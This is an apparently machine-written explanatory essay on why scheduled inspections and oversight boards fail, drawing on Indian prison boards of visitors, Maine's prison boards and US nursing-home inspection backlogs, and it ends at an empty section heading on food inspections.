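# Why scheduled external inspections and oversight boards fail in practice

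## What prescribed inspections and oversight boards are, and where they can fail

A prescribed inspection is an outside inspection that a law, rule or contract requires at set intervals. An oversight board is a group of outsiders appointed to monitor an institution and report on it. Governments use both for prisons, care homes, factories and public agencies, sometimes at the same institution. Inspectors are usually trained officials who check the place against a written standard and then leave. Board members are often lay people who return to one institution for years.

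In the United States, for example, nursing homes that take residents under Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, must undergo periodic inspections of the quality of their care. *Survey and Certification of Long-Term Care Facilities*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), calls this inspection a "standard survey". A state agency must survey each home within 15 months of its previous survey and keep the statewide average interval to 12 months or less. Every standard survey must be unannounced. The team must include a registered nurse and may not include anyone who has worked at the home in the past two years.

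The boards that monitor prisons in England and Wales are an example of oversight boards. The section of the *Prison Act 1952* headed *Visiting committees and boards of visitors* requires the Secretary of State to appoint a group of independent monitors for every prison. Members must visit often, hear prisoners' complaints and report to the minister. Any member may enter at any time and has free access to every prisoner and every part of the prison. The boards also see the prison's records and write an annual report, according to Independent Monitoring Boards' *National IMB priorities*. In evidence to Parliament, Independent Monitoring Boards put first their broad duty to satisfy themselves that prisoners receive humane and just treatment. Members are volunteers, and Lockhart-Mummery's *Is Anyone There?*, a member's account from when the bodies were still called Boards of Visitors, distinguishes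 their role from that of the professional prisons inspectorate. The inspectorate is based on another section of the Act, which gives a Chief Inspector the duty to inspect prisons. The subsection that creates this duty sets no interval, so it does not by itself make the inspectorate's visits prescribed inspections in the sense used here.

Lawmakers prescribe inspections and oversight boards for closed institutions because people there are less able to leave, complain or warn others when something is wrong. A prisoner cannot leave, and the people he wants to complain about may control his post and telephone calls. A resident with dementia may be unable to describe what happened last night, and her daughter may keep quiet for fear that the staff will retaliate against her mother. People who live beside a chemical works may not know what is in the tanks. Visits that take place whether or not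 anyone has complained are meant to make up for this.

### Five tasks, and how one failure hides another

After the law passes, five things must happen for inspections or a board to improve an institution. Someone must appoint the inspectors or members. They must keep to their timetable. They must find out what conditions inside are really like. Someone with power over the institution must respond to their findings. And the body must keep its members, money and legal standing despite the opposition its findings provoke.

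A board can act only once it is constituted, which means that its appointing authority, the official or body that must name its members, has formally appointed them. Under the Prison Act, the Secretary of State "shall" appoint monitors for every prison, while the Crown "may" appoint a Chief Inspector, so a missing board breaches the Act in a way that a vacant inspector's post may not. Authorities sometimes fail to appoint boards even when the law requires it, as with many of India's boards of prison visitors. Many boards also have a quorum, the smallest number of members with which they may lawfully act, so a constituted board can lose the power to act when members leave. For example, a board of seven with a quorum of four cannot adopt a report if resignations leave only three members.

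When a prison's oversight board reports no problems, outsiders can't tell whether it never meets, visits every week and finds a decent prison, or visits every week but speaks only to the governor. The American nursing-home rule partly addresses this problem by allowing federal officials to test a state agency's work with their own "validation survey" within two months of the state's survey. Only a second inspection of this kind can show whether a clean report reflects a good home or a poor inspection. If the state agency shows a pattern of failing to identify deficiencies, the rule treats its performance as inadequate.

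Suppose, for illustration, that a country creates 100 boards and that four in five succeed at each stage they reach. Eighty have members, 64 of those keep to their timetable, about 51 also get accurate information, about 41 also get a response, and about 33 also survive. An observer who looks only for accurate reports that ministers ignored will find ten of the 67 failed boards, the difference between 51 and 41. Failure at a later stage can also cause failure at an earlier one. Members who get no answer to their reports tend to resign, and whoever studies the board next finds empty seats and concludes that the problem was with appointments.

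### General accounts of why oversight fails

One account of why boards fail starts with the appointing authority, which is often the party the board is supposed to watch. In England and Wales, the minister responsible for prisons appoints the monitors and receives their reports, and the Home Secretary appoints those for places of immigration detention. Even a minister who isn't hostile to oversight may be slow to fill a vacancy, because leaving it open causes no immediate trouble and an energetic new member may cause a good deal. There is still a case for the arrangement, since the minister who runs the prisons is also the person who can fix them. The nursing-home rule avoids the conflict in one respect, because states certify whether privately run homes comply, but the federal agency certifies the homes that states run themselves.

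Another explanation is that officials get little credit for funding prevention. An inspector's salary appears in this year's budget, but no official can point to a fire that didn't happen and take credit for it. Legislators have a similar incentive problem. The Wilson Center's *Congressional Oversight Rules* compares routine oversight in the US Congress to panning for gold, with hours of sifting for one politically rewarding nugget, and reports that only 22 percent of respondents to a survey listed oversight as their first or second choice. Preferences are weak evidence of conduct, however, and *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin 2023) uses new data to argue that Congress oversees the executive far more often, and in more ways, than scholars had supposed. Both findings can be true, and a legislature that conducts a great deal of oversight overall may still leave a particular prison or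 agency alone for a decade. Prescribed inspection intervals are meant to prevent such gaps.

Public attention also fades. When a death or a fire puts an institution in the news, legislators respond by requiring annual inspections, which must continue after the coverage ends. The law's sponsors get credit when it passes, but almost none for funding the inspections years later.

Institutional drift often follows, in which the duty stays in law while practice moves away from it. Repealing the duty would require a public argument and a vote, but visits can fall behind schedule without either, and without any one official deciding that they should. The gap between law and practice can even become part of official documents. The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) oversees the state agencies that inspect nursing homes. The regulation sets a maximum of 15 months between inspections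 and a statewide average of 12, but CMS's list of priorities for those agencies sets 15.9 and 12.9. The extra 0.9 months may only reflect a convention for counting in whole months, so it is not proof of neglect, but it does change the thresholds for detecting neglect.

The two most important of those figures are coverage and the backlog. Coverage is the share of institutions due for inspection that inspectors visited within the required interval. The backlog is the institutions whose required inspection is overdue. For example, a region has 40 care homes, all due for a visit within 15 months of the last one. Inspectors reach 30 of them on time and four a fortnight late, and the other six are overdue and still waiting. Coverage is 30/40, or 75 percent, and the backlog is six homes. The four late visits count against coverage, but those homes are no longer in the backlog. If the limit were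 15.9 months, the same visits would give coverage of 34/40, or 85 percent.

Average intervals can be even more misleading. Under the American rule, a state computes its average from the gap between each home's two most recent standard surveys. A home that has not been inspected for three years still contributes only its last completed interval, perhaps 11 months, and the three years are not counted until the next inspection. A limit on the interval for each home, with a count of the homes now past it, reveals these overdue inspections.

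### Police patrols and fire alarms

Some political scientists doubt that routine inspection is the best use of an overseer's time. The classic statement of this view is *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), which concerns how the US Congress supervises federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for trouble itself by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing in the field and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it enables citizens and interest groups to look for trouble by giving them access to information and standing to challenge decisions in court, and by making it easier for them to act together.

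*The Bureaucracy*, an MIT lecture (Magazinnik, 2020), explains why rational legislators prefer alarms to patrols. Members of Congress want re-election, so they seek credit and avoid blame. A patrol uses their own resources and may well turn up problems that no constituent minds about. With an alarm, the groups that raise it do the monitoring, and members can focus on the complaints that voters would thank them for settling. The scarcity of patrols is therefore no sign that Congress has neglected its job. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) restates this argument and notes that alarms also have a deterrent effect, since officials who expect someone to sound one may behave well beforehand. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a dispute over whether Congress really controls the officials it delegates to. One camp of scholars holds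 that delegating to experts amounts to abdication because the experts will mislead legislators, while another trusts oversight to prevent this.

The argument is persuasive for a farm lobby or an airline, but much less so for people in custody or care, because it needs somebody who is able to raise the alarm. Bawn, in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, observes that the alarms are by definition groups that the agency's decisions affect, and that Congress can choose which of them to help by making access easier. Prisoners are affected, but they cannot easily organise, and in many places they cannot vote. They also have little to offer legislators, whereas interest groups both complain and subsidise the legislators who take up their cause (Hall and Miler, 2008). Complaints must compete for attention too. Bellodi, in *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy*,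 used 13 million public comments on proposed federal rules to show that members of Congress respond to alarms selectively.

Some wrongs are also unlikely to produce a complaint. Cameron and Gordon draw on the economist Canice Prendergast's observation that an agency's clients complain when officials wrongly refuse them something but not when officials wrongly grant it. By the same logic, a prisoner may report a beating but is unlikely to report the guard who sells him a telephone. In their own analysis, which deals with election campaigns, Cameron and Gordon add that an alarm raised by an interested party carries weight only if the audience can check it with almost no effort. Otherwise the accused can dismiss it as false. This is an even greater problem in closed institutions such as prisons, where outsiders cannot check a prisoner's word against an officer's without going in.

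Relatives, lawyers, staff and reporters can raise the alarm on behalf of those inside, but they often do so late. Selin gives the example of a Facebook group in which US Border Patrol agents took part in misconduct. The press exposed it in 2019, although the agency had known of the misconduct for years. Below the federal level, fewer outsiders may be watching. Seifter (2018) argues that civic groups and the media monitor the federal executive closely, but that scholars have paid little attention to whether they constrain state executives, which do much of the governing. Even killings by police often go unreported, and Cook and Fortunato (2022), in *The Politics of Police Data*, attribute this partly to state legislatures' limited capacity for oversight.

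Complaints are still useful, and sensible designs combine them with inspections. The nursing-home rule requires the state agency to review every complaint, and to send inspectors when a violation looks possible and only a visit can confirm whether it occurred. A prison monitor who walks the wings and listens to prisoners is inspecting the prison while also hearing complaints from people who could not otherwise make them. She can also check what they tell her.

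For closed institutions, the theory is more useful for explaining why patrols lapse. If legislators gain little from patrols, they will be slow to defend the funding and slow to notice when patrols stop. A missed inspection seldom prompts a complaint. Care home residents, for example, rarely know when an inspection is due, and missing one does not itself cause an injury they could complain about.

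### The trouble with studying only failures

The public learns most of what it knows about oversight bodies from inquiries that follow a disaster and trace it back to a missed inspection. These inquiries can establish in detail what went wrong in one place, but they are poor guides to causes in general because they only examine cases that ended in disaster.

A study of failed boards alone cannot show whether the way they were appointed contributed to their failure. Suppose a researcher examines 20 failed boards and finds that 18 of them, or 90 percent, were appointed by the ministry they oversaw. If the country has 200 boards and ministries appointed 180 of them, then 10 percent of the ministry-appointed boards failed (18 of 180), and so did 10 percent of the others (2 of 20). The method of appointment made no difference, but the researcher could not have discovered this without also counting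 the boards that didn't fail. The same caution applies to the general accounts above. Thin budgets and fading attention are common, and many bodies that do their work probably have both.

Successes are harder to find than failures, partly because prevented deaths go unrecorded, but there are some in neighbouring fields. *Congress in the Administrative State*, published in the *Washington University Law Review*, finds that oversight hearings significantly affect what agencies do, even though Congress is badly designed for holding them. Hearings are very different from prison visits, so the finding cannot settle whether inspections work, but it is evidence against the view that oversight by a reluctant overseer must be ineffective. The most informative comparisons are between places with the same law, such as two states under the same federal rule where one inspects its homes on time and the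 other does not.

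## Appointing the board: India's prison visitors

India allows this kind of comparison because its states appoint their own prison boards under rules that descend from one law, the Prisons Act 1894. The Act itself creates no boards, but section 59(25) leaves the states to make rules for the "appointment and guidance of visitors of prisons", which they have put in their prison manuals. *Prisons in India* (Baranwal, Chouksey and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Supreme Court's research centre, notes that the manuals differ because the Constitution gives control of prisons to the states. Commonwealth Human Rights Initiative (2016), a non-governmental organisation based in New Delhi, found in the first of two national surveys that every state's rules nonetheless provide for a Board of Visitors.

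A board has official and non-official visitors. Official visitors are members because of another post they hold, and include judges, medical officers and local heads of departments such as education and agriculture. Non-official visitors are lay people whom the government appoints, usually for two or three years. The district magistrate, who is the district's senior administrator, chairs the board in all but five states. Most boards must meet every quarter. Members also visit the prison between meetings, write what they see in a visitors' book and make recommendations to the authorities.

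State governments usually appoint lay visitors, but in many states they act only on a recommendation from the district magistrate or the divisional commissioner above him. In some states all the visitors together form the board, so it exists as soon as the government has named the lay members. In others the board is a smaller group, and the district magistrate must issue a separate order to form it. The process can therefore stall with the official who should recommend names, the government that should approve them, or the magistrate who should form the board.

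### Two national surveys

For its first survey, the Initiative used India's Right to Information Act, which lets anyone request official records. In November 2014 it asked the states and territories who their visitors were, when they had constituted their boards and how often the boards had met. It scored each state on the average of four percentages: jails with any lay visitors, jails with the full number, jails with a board, and required meetings held. Of the 29 states and territories it ranked, four had boards in all their jails, nine had them in some and 16 had none. Only seven had held any meetings. Across the country, the boards of five jails out of 1,382 had met as often as required, four in Meghalaya and one in Goa. This well-known figure, under half of one percent, measures only meetings. The survey did not count visits by individual members, because most states had not progressed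 beyond appointing members.

The second survey, Commonwealth Human Rights Initiative's *Looking into the Haze* (2019), did count visits. It describes the situation on 1 June 2018 at the 491 prisons that supplied information.

| What the rules require | Number found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A constituted board | 119 of 491 prisons | 24.2% |
| Lay visitors appointed | 257 of 491 prisons | 52.3% |
| Full number of lay visitors | 223 of those 257 prisons | 86.8% |
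| Board meetings | 100 of 502 due | 19.9% |
| Visits by lay visitors | 293 of 2,766 due | 10.6% |

Lay visitors had been appointed at 257 prisons but only 119 had a board, so at least 138 prisons had lay visitors and no board. Where governments appointed lay visitors, they usually appointed enough, so a shortage of volunteers alone cannot explain the shortage of boards. The 892 people appointed made about one visit for every three appointees.

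The percentages for meetings and visits overstate oversight across all prisons because they leave out prisons with no board. The Initiative counted the meetings due from the date each board began, at the frequency in that state's rules. The 119 boards were due to hold an average of 4.2 meetings each. If the other 372 prisons had each had as many due, the total would have been about 2,070, and the 100 meetings that took place would have been about 5 percent of it rather than 19.9 percent.

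Missing answers matter even more, because the 491 prisons are a little over a third of the 1,382 jails in the first survey, and the Initiative calculated performance only for prisons that sent information. If prisons without a board were less likely to reply, the published rates are too high. Bad record-keeping could make the rates too low, since a board may have met without leaving minutes that anyone could find. Taking 1,382 as a rough national total, the share of prisons with a board could have been anywhere from 9 percent, if none of the prisons that didn't reply had one, to 73 percent, if all of them did. The lower end is more plausible, but the survey can't establish it. The replies also need some caution, because many jails in the first survey did not know the difference between a Board of Visitors and other monitoring committees, and the Initiative accepted the states' answers as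 true.

The two national results, under 1 percent for early 2015 and 19.9 percent for 2018, measure different things, so the higher figure is not evidence that boards improved enormously. The 2015 figure is the share of all jails whose boards met every time they should have, and it counts jails in the four states that supplied no information (Andhra Pradesh, Jammu and Kashmir, Madhya Pradesh and Tamil Nadu) as failures. The 2018 figure is the share of required meetings that were held, and it excludes prisons that supplied no information.

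Individual states are easier to compare. Sikkim, Mizoram and Nagaland scored zero in the first survey and at least 50 percent in the second. Sikkim and the Andaman and Nicobar Islands went from having no boards to having one for every prison in about three years, under the same Act. Haryana, Himachal Pradesh, Jharkhand, Kerala, Puducherry, and Daman and Diu scored zero in the first survey and still reported neither boards nor lay visitors in the second. Meghalaya, the only state with full marks in 2015, is missing from the 2018 list of states at 50 percent or more. Its boards may have lapsed, or it may not have replied.

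### Why the seats stay empty

Most of the vacancies arose without anyone refusing to appoint visitors. The Commonwealth Human Rights Initiative found that lay visitors' terms had expired in Puducherry in July 2006, in Manipur in October 2008 and in Daman and Diu in October 2010, and that nobody had started the procedure for replacing them. One jail in Odisha had last received a lay visitor in 1997. Unusually, Dadra and Nagar Haveli gave a reason for never having constituted a board, saying it "never felt the need".

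The rules should require the search for new members to start before the current terms expire. The Initiative proposes that each jail remind the district magistrate and the state's home department six months before a term ends. A stronger rule would let members stay until their successors take over. This would prevent the board from lapsing, but it would also reduce the pressure to replace them.

The rules are often vague about what the government must do and when. About half of the manuals in the first survey set no interval for constituting a board. Six states left the number of lay visitors to the government's discretion, and only one of them, Delhi, had appointed any. Of the other 23 states ranked, 13 had. The groups are small, and not all the states are independent cases, since Haryana still uses Punjab's old manual. But the difference is unsurprising, because a government that may appoint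 as many visitors as it thinks fit can appoint none without clearly breaking the rule. If the rules set a minimum number and a date, a failure to appoint would clearly break them. The Initiative suggests constituting the board within seven days of naming the lay visitors.

Deadlines can also be too frequent. Delhi, Haryana, Himachal Pradesh, Punjab and Tripura had to form a new board every three months, which the Initiative describes as a heavy burden on already overworked officials. In 2015, Tripura had boards in all its jails and the other four had none. Delhi is the best evidence that the three-month rule did harm, because it had lay visitors at some jails but no boards. Haryana, Himachal Pradesh and Punjab had failed at an earlier step, because they had no lay visitors to put on a board.

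The cost of travel can discourage lay visitors, who are unpaid, but it is only a partial explanation. At least five states provided a travel allowance, and their scores in the first survey were 75 percent (Arunachal Pradesh), 67 (Goa and Gujarat), 8 (Maharashtra) and zero (Sikkim). An allowance may help appointed members to visit, but it can't make a government appoint them. The method of selection probably matters as much. The Initiative's earlier research found that governments drew lay visitors almost entirely from party members, often without telling them beforehand and without training them afterwards. Asking for written consent, another of the Initiative's proposals, would at least exclude people who never meant to serve.

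Official members get their seats automatically with their posts, which seems to solve the vacancy problem, but they have difficulty finding the time. A district magistrate coordinates all the local administrative units, and the prison board is one duty among many. In January 2015 every jail in Chhattisgarh had a board with its full number of lay visitors, but none of these boards had met. The state still scored 75 percent because it got 100 on three of the four measures and zero on the fourth.

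In Delhi, Haryana, Himachal Pradesh and Punjab, the magistrate also chose the dates of meetings, and the rules set no minimum number. Five other states and territories scheduled meetings for January, April, July and October. Four of the five had boards, and three of those had held at least one meeting, compared with four of the nine other states with boards. These numbers are too small to prove that fixed months work, particularly as Gujarat copied its rules from Maharashtra, but rules can easily name the months. They could also let any three members call a meeting if the chair has not, and name a deputy for each official.

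The Initiative wants appointments to lapse automatically when a lay visitor makes fewer than five visits a year and writes nothing useful in the visitors' book. This could do damage, because removing idle visitors makes sense only if somebody is sure to replace them. The second survey recorded 293 visits, so at most 58 of the 892 visitors could have made five. A strict rule on visits alone would have emptied most of the seats, and the governments that had been slow to fill them the first time would have had to start again.

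### Giving the appointment to someone else

Unlike the remedies so far, a default appointment rule deals with an appointing authority that does nothing. It transfers the choice to someone else after a set time. The US state of Maine adopted one in 2026 for its five prison boards of visitors, each of which should have seven members appointed by the governor. Davis's *After years of vacancies, Mills makes progress filling prison oversight boards* reports that several boards had become nonfunctional and that some had failed to send the legislature their annual reports. Under the new law, the governor must tell a legislative committee about a vacancy within five days and fill it within 90. If she doesn't, the president of the state Senate and the speaker of the House must fill it.

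The law took effect on 29 July, so the governor, Janet Mills, had until 27 October to fill the existing vacancies. She appointed six people in early October. After the deadline, a legislator who had co-sponsored the law sent the two presiding officers her own list of candidates. The speaker's office asked Mills whether she had people in mind and deferred to her when told that she did. Mills appointed 12 more people on 5 November. The 18 appointments followed years of vacancies, but still no board had all seven members. By Davis's count, about 26 of the five boards' 35 seats were filled, two of them by members whose terms had expired in 2024.

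The default probably helped, but its effect can't be separated from Mills's own reasons to clear the list of appointments before she was due to leave office in January. Her office said that a governor of Maine makes more than 2,000 appointments to over 300 boards and commissions, and that workload explains delay more simply than hostility to oversight does. A deadline can move one board ahead of the others. But the substitutes were politicians who faced no deadline and could decline to act as easily as the governor had.

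A law could fill overdue seats automatically, though Maine's does not. It could require a bar association or a human rights commission to keep a list of willing candidates. If the governor had not filled a seat within 90 days, the first qualified person on the list would take it. The purpose would be to reduce the governor's control over who monitors the state's prisons, and opponents would probably object for that reason.

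Even a good default needs candidates who meet the law's conditions. Maine reserves some seats for people with particular experience, and several were still empty in November, including seats for mental health professionals and for former prisoners on the women's board. Reserved seats bring in knowledge that a board would otherwise lack, but a board should be able to act even when some of them are empty.

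### Court orders as a substitute

Indian courts have tried to set the missing deadline for appointing boards. Commonwealth Human Rights Initiative traces Supreme Court directions on prison visitors to a 1988 case, and the Ministry of Home Affairs issued an advisory on appointing lay visitors in 2011. In September 2017, in a case about inhuman conditions in Indian prisons, the Supreme Court told the states to set up boards by 30 November that year. Six months after the deadline, fewer than a quarter of the prisons in the second survey had a board.

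A dispute in Tamil Nadu shows how a case can end without settling whether anyone has been appointed. According to *People's Watch vs The Home Secretary* (Mahadevan, 2023), a Madras High Court judgment, the human rights organisation People's Watch had already brought one case to get lay visitors appointed to the state's jails. The court closed it in August 2017 after the government produced an order of appointment dated the day before. The organisation returned to court, saying that five prisons had lay visitors and 48 did not. The government replied that it had appointed them at all prisons, but a later affidavit described its efforts to appoint them at the remaining ones. The affidavit also stated that the August 2017 order concerned a different body, which advises on the early release of prisoners. If that is right, the court closed the first case on the basis of appointments to the wrong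 board.

The Supreme Court later relied on Boards of Visitors without establishing that they existed. In October 2024, in *Sukanya Shantha v. Union of India*, it banned caste discrimination in prisons, including the allocation of work by caste. To check that the practice had stopped, it ordered district legal aid authorities to inspect prisons jointly with the boards. On 30 July 2026, S. Muralidhar, the lawyer assisting the court, told the judges that no state or territory had set up boards district by district. The court then directed all of them to do so, with the principal district judge as chair, according to the legal news service LiveLaw.

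Six states and territories had reported boards for all their prisons in 2018, so Muralidhar's statement does not mean that India had no prison boards. He was applying the Model Prison Manual of 2016, the central government's template for the state manuals, and a board formed under an older manual may not have satisfied it. His written report listed the notifications setting up district boards under the heading "information awaited", so some states may have had boards but failed to send the papers. Nine years after the 2017 order, the court still lacked a reliable list of which boards existed.

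The new order, as quoted by LiveLaw, requires reports from the states by 3 September and sets a hearing for 10 September. Later press accounts add a four-week limit for constituting the boards. Daily Excelsior's *'Very Sad' That 23 States, UTs Not Yet Responded To Centre* reports that by the hearing on 3 November, 23 of India's 36 states and territories had not answered the central government's request for information. The judges gave them one last opportunity and warned that they would otherwise summon the states' most senior civil servants in person. The next hearing is on 13 January 2027.

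Haryana, which had reported no boards in either survey, notified boards for all 20 of its jails on 30 October 2026, about two months after the four-week deadline. The court's order is the obvious cause, since the state government cited it and had gone years without forming the boards. Inspections had not yet begun, but a human rights official who will sit on the boards said they might start the following month, according to The Tribune's *Haryana sets up 'Boards of Visitors' for all 20 jails* (2026).

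The new boards could repeat the old problem with official members, because they are made up mostly of officials. Hindustan Times' *Haryana sets up district-level boards to monitor jails* (2026) lists the district judge, the district magistrate, the police superintendent, the heads of about nine other local services, three state legislators and a representative of the state's human rights commission. Only two members are lay people, both social workers. Each board must visit its jail once a quarter with a quorum of the chair and any three other members, so a visit can take place without either social worker. The human rights commission has nominated one man, its assistant registrar, as its representative. If he sits on all 20 boards, he would have to make 80 inspections a year to attend every required visit.

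Court orders work best when a judge can verify compliance from a document, such as a state's notification listing the members it has appointed. It is harder for a judge to check whether the members visit the jail, and the order has force only while somebody keeps pursuing the case. Since July, the judges have spent three hearings mostly trying to find out what the states have done. A rule with its own deadline and default appointee would apply each time a term expired, without a new petition. Without such a rule, Haryana's boards will need a new petition when their first lay members leave, unless the Supreme Court is still holding hearings by then.

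## Keeping to the inspection timetable

Once an oversight body has its members or inspectors, it must keep visiting on time. American nursing homes are the best place to study this, because every state has the same 15-month limit between inspections and the federal government publishes inspection dates, so outsiders can count the homes that are overdue.

### How many nursing homes are overdue

The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found that 8 percent of nursing homes were overdue for inspection in June 2020 and 71 percent in May 2021. The share then fell, although the sources do not all define "overdue" the same way. Skilled Nursing News' *CMS Finds Deepening Backlog in Nursing Home Inspections* put it at about 30 percent in February 2023, and the news service Stacker put it at nearly a quarter in 2024. The latest national figures, from the health policy organisation KFF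 in *A Closer Look at Deficiencies in Nursing Homes* (2026), imply 13 percent.

| Date | Homes counted as overdue | Share |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | At least 16 months since the last routine inspection | 8% |
| 31 May 2021 | At least 16 months | 71% (10,913 of 15,295) |
| February 2023 | Past the 15-month limit | About 30% (4,500 of 15,000) |
| 2024 | More than 15 months | Nearly 25% (3,573 homes) |
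| May 2026 | No routine inspection since February 2025 | 13% |

The later counts start at 15 months, so they include some homes that HHS OIG would have left out, and the real fall since 2021 is slightly larger than the table shows. The share in 2026 was still above the 8 percent of June 2020.

Stacker also reports that about 90 percent of homes were inspected each calendar year before the pandemic, 27 percent in 2020 and 66 percent in 2023. Some of the 34 percent not inspected in 2023 may not have been overdue at the end of that year, because a home last inspected in December 2022 had until March 2024.

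A few states have backlogs far above the national figure. ProPublica's *Nursing Home Inspect*, a public database, lists the states with the most homes that have gone two years or more without a routine inspection. In October 2026, the share was 85 percent in Alabama, 57 percent in Virginia and 56 percent in Washington, DC. New York was next at 19 percent. Virginia's own count in July was 120 of 291 homes, or 41 percent. The three months between the two Virginia counts can't easily explain the gap, so the database's federal data probably lag behind the state's.

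The average time between inspections can rise even as the backlog of overdue inspections shrinks. *Nursing Home Oversight Trends During COVID-19 and the Current Survey Backlog* (2024) measured the time between each home's two most recent routine inspections. For homes with one star, the lowest federal quality rating, the average rose from 16.2 months in November 2021 to 20.7 in November 2023, while the share of homes overdue for inspection fell. A long gap enters the average only after an inspection ends it, so a state that inspects the homes that have waited longest will report a worse average than one that doesn't.

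### Why inspections fell behind

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) suspended routine inspections in March 2020 to keep inspectors from carrying the coronavirus into nursing homes. In August it let states resume "as soon as they have the resources" but set no date for clearing the backlog. In November 2021 it told states to resume routine inspections and waived the ones they had missed.

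The suspension explains why the backlog grew so quickly, but not why it varied so much between states. It applied to every state, yet by May 2021 the overdue share ranged from 22 to 96 percent. Late inspections were also a problem before the pandemic.

Federal money for inspections has not kept up with costs. CMS told Stacker in 2024 that funding had not changed in nine years. If costs rise by 2.5 percent a year, a flat budget pays for 20 percent fewer inspections after nine years. After the 2025 government shutdown, state agencies again received funding at the 2024 level, according to LAO's *CMS Memo Addresses Survey and Certification Recovery* (2025).

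States also struggle to recruit inspectors. In August 2023, Kentucky had filled only 30 of its 83 nurse inspector posts, according to LexingtonKY.news' *Kentucky is next to last in currency of nursing home inspections* (2023). The official in charge blamed a national shortage of nurses, while many state agencies say they can't offer competitive pay. At the time, about 73 percent of Kentucky's 277 nursing homes had gone more than two years without a routine inspection.

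Newly hired inspectors need training before they can work alone. The seven inspectors Virginia hired in October 2025 could not inspect alone until they passed the federal qualifying test in April 2026, according to the Virginia Department of Health's *Nursing Home Oversight Plan*. Experienced inspectors have to train the recruits, so a hiring drive may reduce the number of inspections at first.

Those experienced inspectors also investigate complaints. CMS expected more than 90,000 complaint inspections in 2025, up 13 percent from 2022. Virginia sorts complaints into classes with time limits of three, 15 and 45 days, and inspectors will usually handle a complaint with a three-day limit before a routine inspection with a 15-month limit. The Trump administration has made it policy to put complaints first, according to KFF.

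Inspectors who put complaints first can miss problems that nobody complains about. KFF found that routine inspections identified three-quarters of all deficiencies, the official term for failures to meet federal standards. Routine visits cover much more than complaint visits, so this doesn't prove that they find more in the same amount of time. But *Nursing Home Oversight Trends* cites research showing that homes with more dementia patients have fewer substantiated complaints.

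The federal government then shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025 because Congress had not approved its funding. Federal law requires the inspections, but carrying them out without funding was illegal. CMS's *Contingency Plans* (2025), a memo to state agencies, prohibited routine nursing-home inspections and allowed only urgent work, such as investigating complaints of harm or immediate danger. Inspections of medical laboratories continued because the laboratories pay for them through fees.

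When the federal government shut down, inspectors in Washington State had four hours to wrap up federal work, according to *Impacts From Federal Government Shut Down* (2025), a letter to homes from the state's Department of Social and Health Services. The state's own licensing rules also require an inspection every 15.99 months. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) let states continue licensing inspections at their own expense but warned them not to assume these would count as federal inspections.

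The shutdown lasted 43 days. A state that needs 240 inspections a year would miss about 28 if it stopped for that long. CMS later told states that they could claim federal money for work back to 1 October, but states that had stopped could not recover the lost weeks. The shutdown also reduced the number of federal validation surveys of the states' work.

### How a shortage of inspectors becomes a backlog

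Suppose a state has 300 homes, each due for inspection every 15 months, and just enough inspectors to do the required 20 inspections a month. If complaints take up a fifth of the inspectors' time, they can do only 16 a month. If they always go next to the home that has waited longest, they need 300/16 = 18.75 months to visit them all. Each home is then overdue for the last 3.75 months of every cycle. At any time, 3.75/18.75 = 20 percent of the homes, or 60, are overdue.

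At first, 20 homes come due for inspection each month and inspectors visit 16, so the backlog grows by four homes a month. After 15 months it reaches 60 and stops growing, because the homes then coming due are those inspected at the slower rate of 16 a month. A stable backlog may therefore mean only that the agency has settled into a slower cycle. If the agency regained its full capacity of 240 inspections a year, it would need another 15 months to clear the backlog.

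Suppose inspectors visit the easy homes first, such as those near the office or those with few problems to write up. They can keep 240 homes on a 15-month cycle with the same 192 inspections a year, but they never reach the other 60.

| | Oldest cases first | Easy homes first |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections a year | 192 | 192 |
| Interval | 18.75 months for all homes | 15 months for 240 homes |
| Homes overdue at any time | 60 (20%) | 60 (20%) |
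| Coverage | 0% | 80% |
| Longest wait | 18.75 months | No limit |

Both methods leave 20 percent of homes overdue. Visiting easy homes first produces better figures for coverage and the average interval, but it abandons 60 homes that are probably the most remote or the worst run. To tell the two methods apart, an overseer needs to know how long the most overdue home has waited. Counting inspections also gives an agency a reason to avoid overdue homes, because they take longer to inspect. According to Virginia's plan, inspectors must review more records when the last visit was long ago.

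### Virginia and Kentucky try to catch up

In January 2026, Virginia had about 214 homes whose last routine inspection was at least 16 months earlier. By July, the number had fallen to 170 of its 291 homes. Virginia had also visited every home last inspected in 2021 or 2022, so it did not make this progress by choosing the easy cases. Its target is to have no more than about 85 homes due or overdue on 1 January 2027.

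The target follows from how many inspections the state can do. Its own inspectors complete about 13 a month, or 78 in half a year. With 170 homes already overdue and 23 more coming due by January, that would leave 115 (170 + 23 − 78). A contractor should complete another 30 to 36, leaving 79 to 85. Virginia had previously assumed it would clear the whole backlog by January. The new target is more realistic, but it leaves almost no room for a resignation or a rush of complaints.

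The plan has a bigger problem in late 2027, when Virginia expects to finish clearing the backlog. Its monthly targets from July 2026 to December 2027 add up to between 291 and 297 inspections, or about one per home. To inspect each of the 291 homes at least every 15.9 months, the limit the state uses, Virginia needs about 18 inspections a month. The targets fall to 14 a month from July 2027 and 11 in December, just as the homes visited in summer 2026 come due again. Virginia could fall behind again unless it adds those repeat visits to its targets.

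Kentucky seems to have caught up. WDRB (2026), a Louisville broadcaster, reported that a state audit for the 2025 fiscal year found 162 of 190 inspections late, some by as much as 51 months. State officials said that by March 2026 all 268 homes had been inspected on time, after the state hired contractors. Both claims can be true, because most inspections will be late while inspectors are clearing a backlog. Kentucky's absence from ProPublica's October list gives the officials' claim some support. The list covers the eight places with the highest shares of homes that had gone more than two years without an inspection, the lowest share being 12 percent.

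The state auditor, Allison Ball, credited her office's audits for the recovery. In *Auditor Ball's Office Reveals More Problems Within Kentucky's Executive Branch Cabinets* (2026), she said the late inspections had been a repeat finding for over three years and listed federal inspection money among the funds at risk. The governor's office accused her of playing political games. The contractors did the inspections, but repeated audits may have made it harder for the state to put off hiring them. If so, the audits took years to have an effect.

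### An impossible target for food inspections

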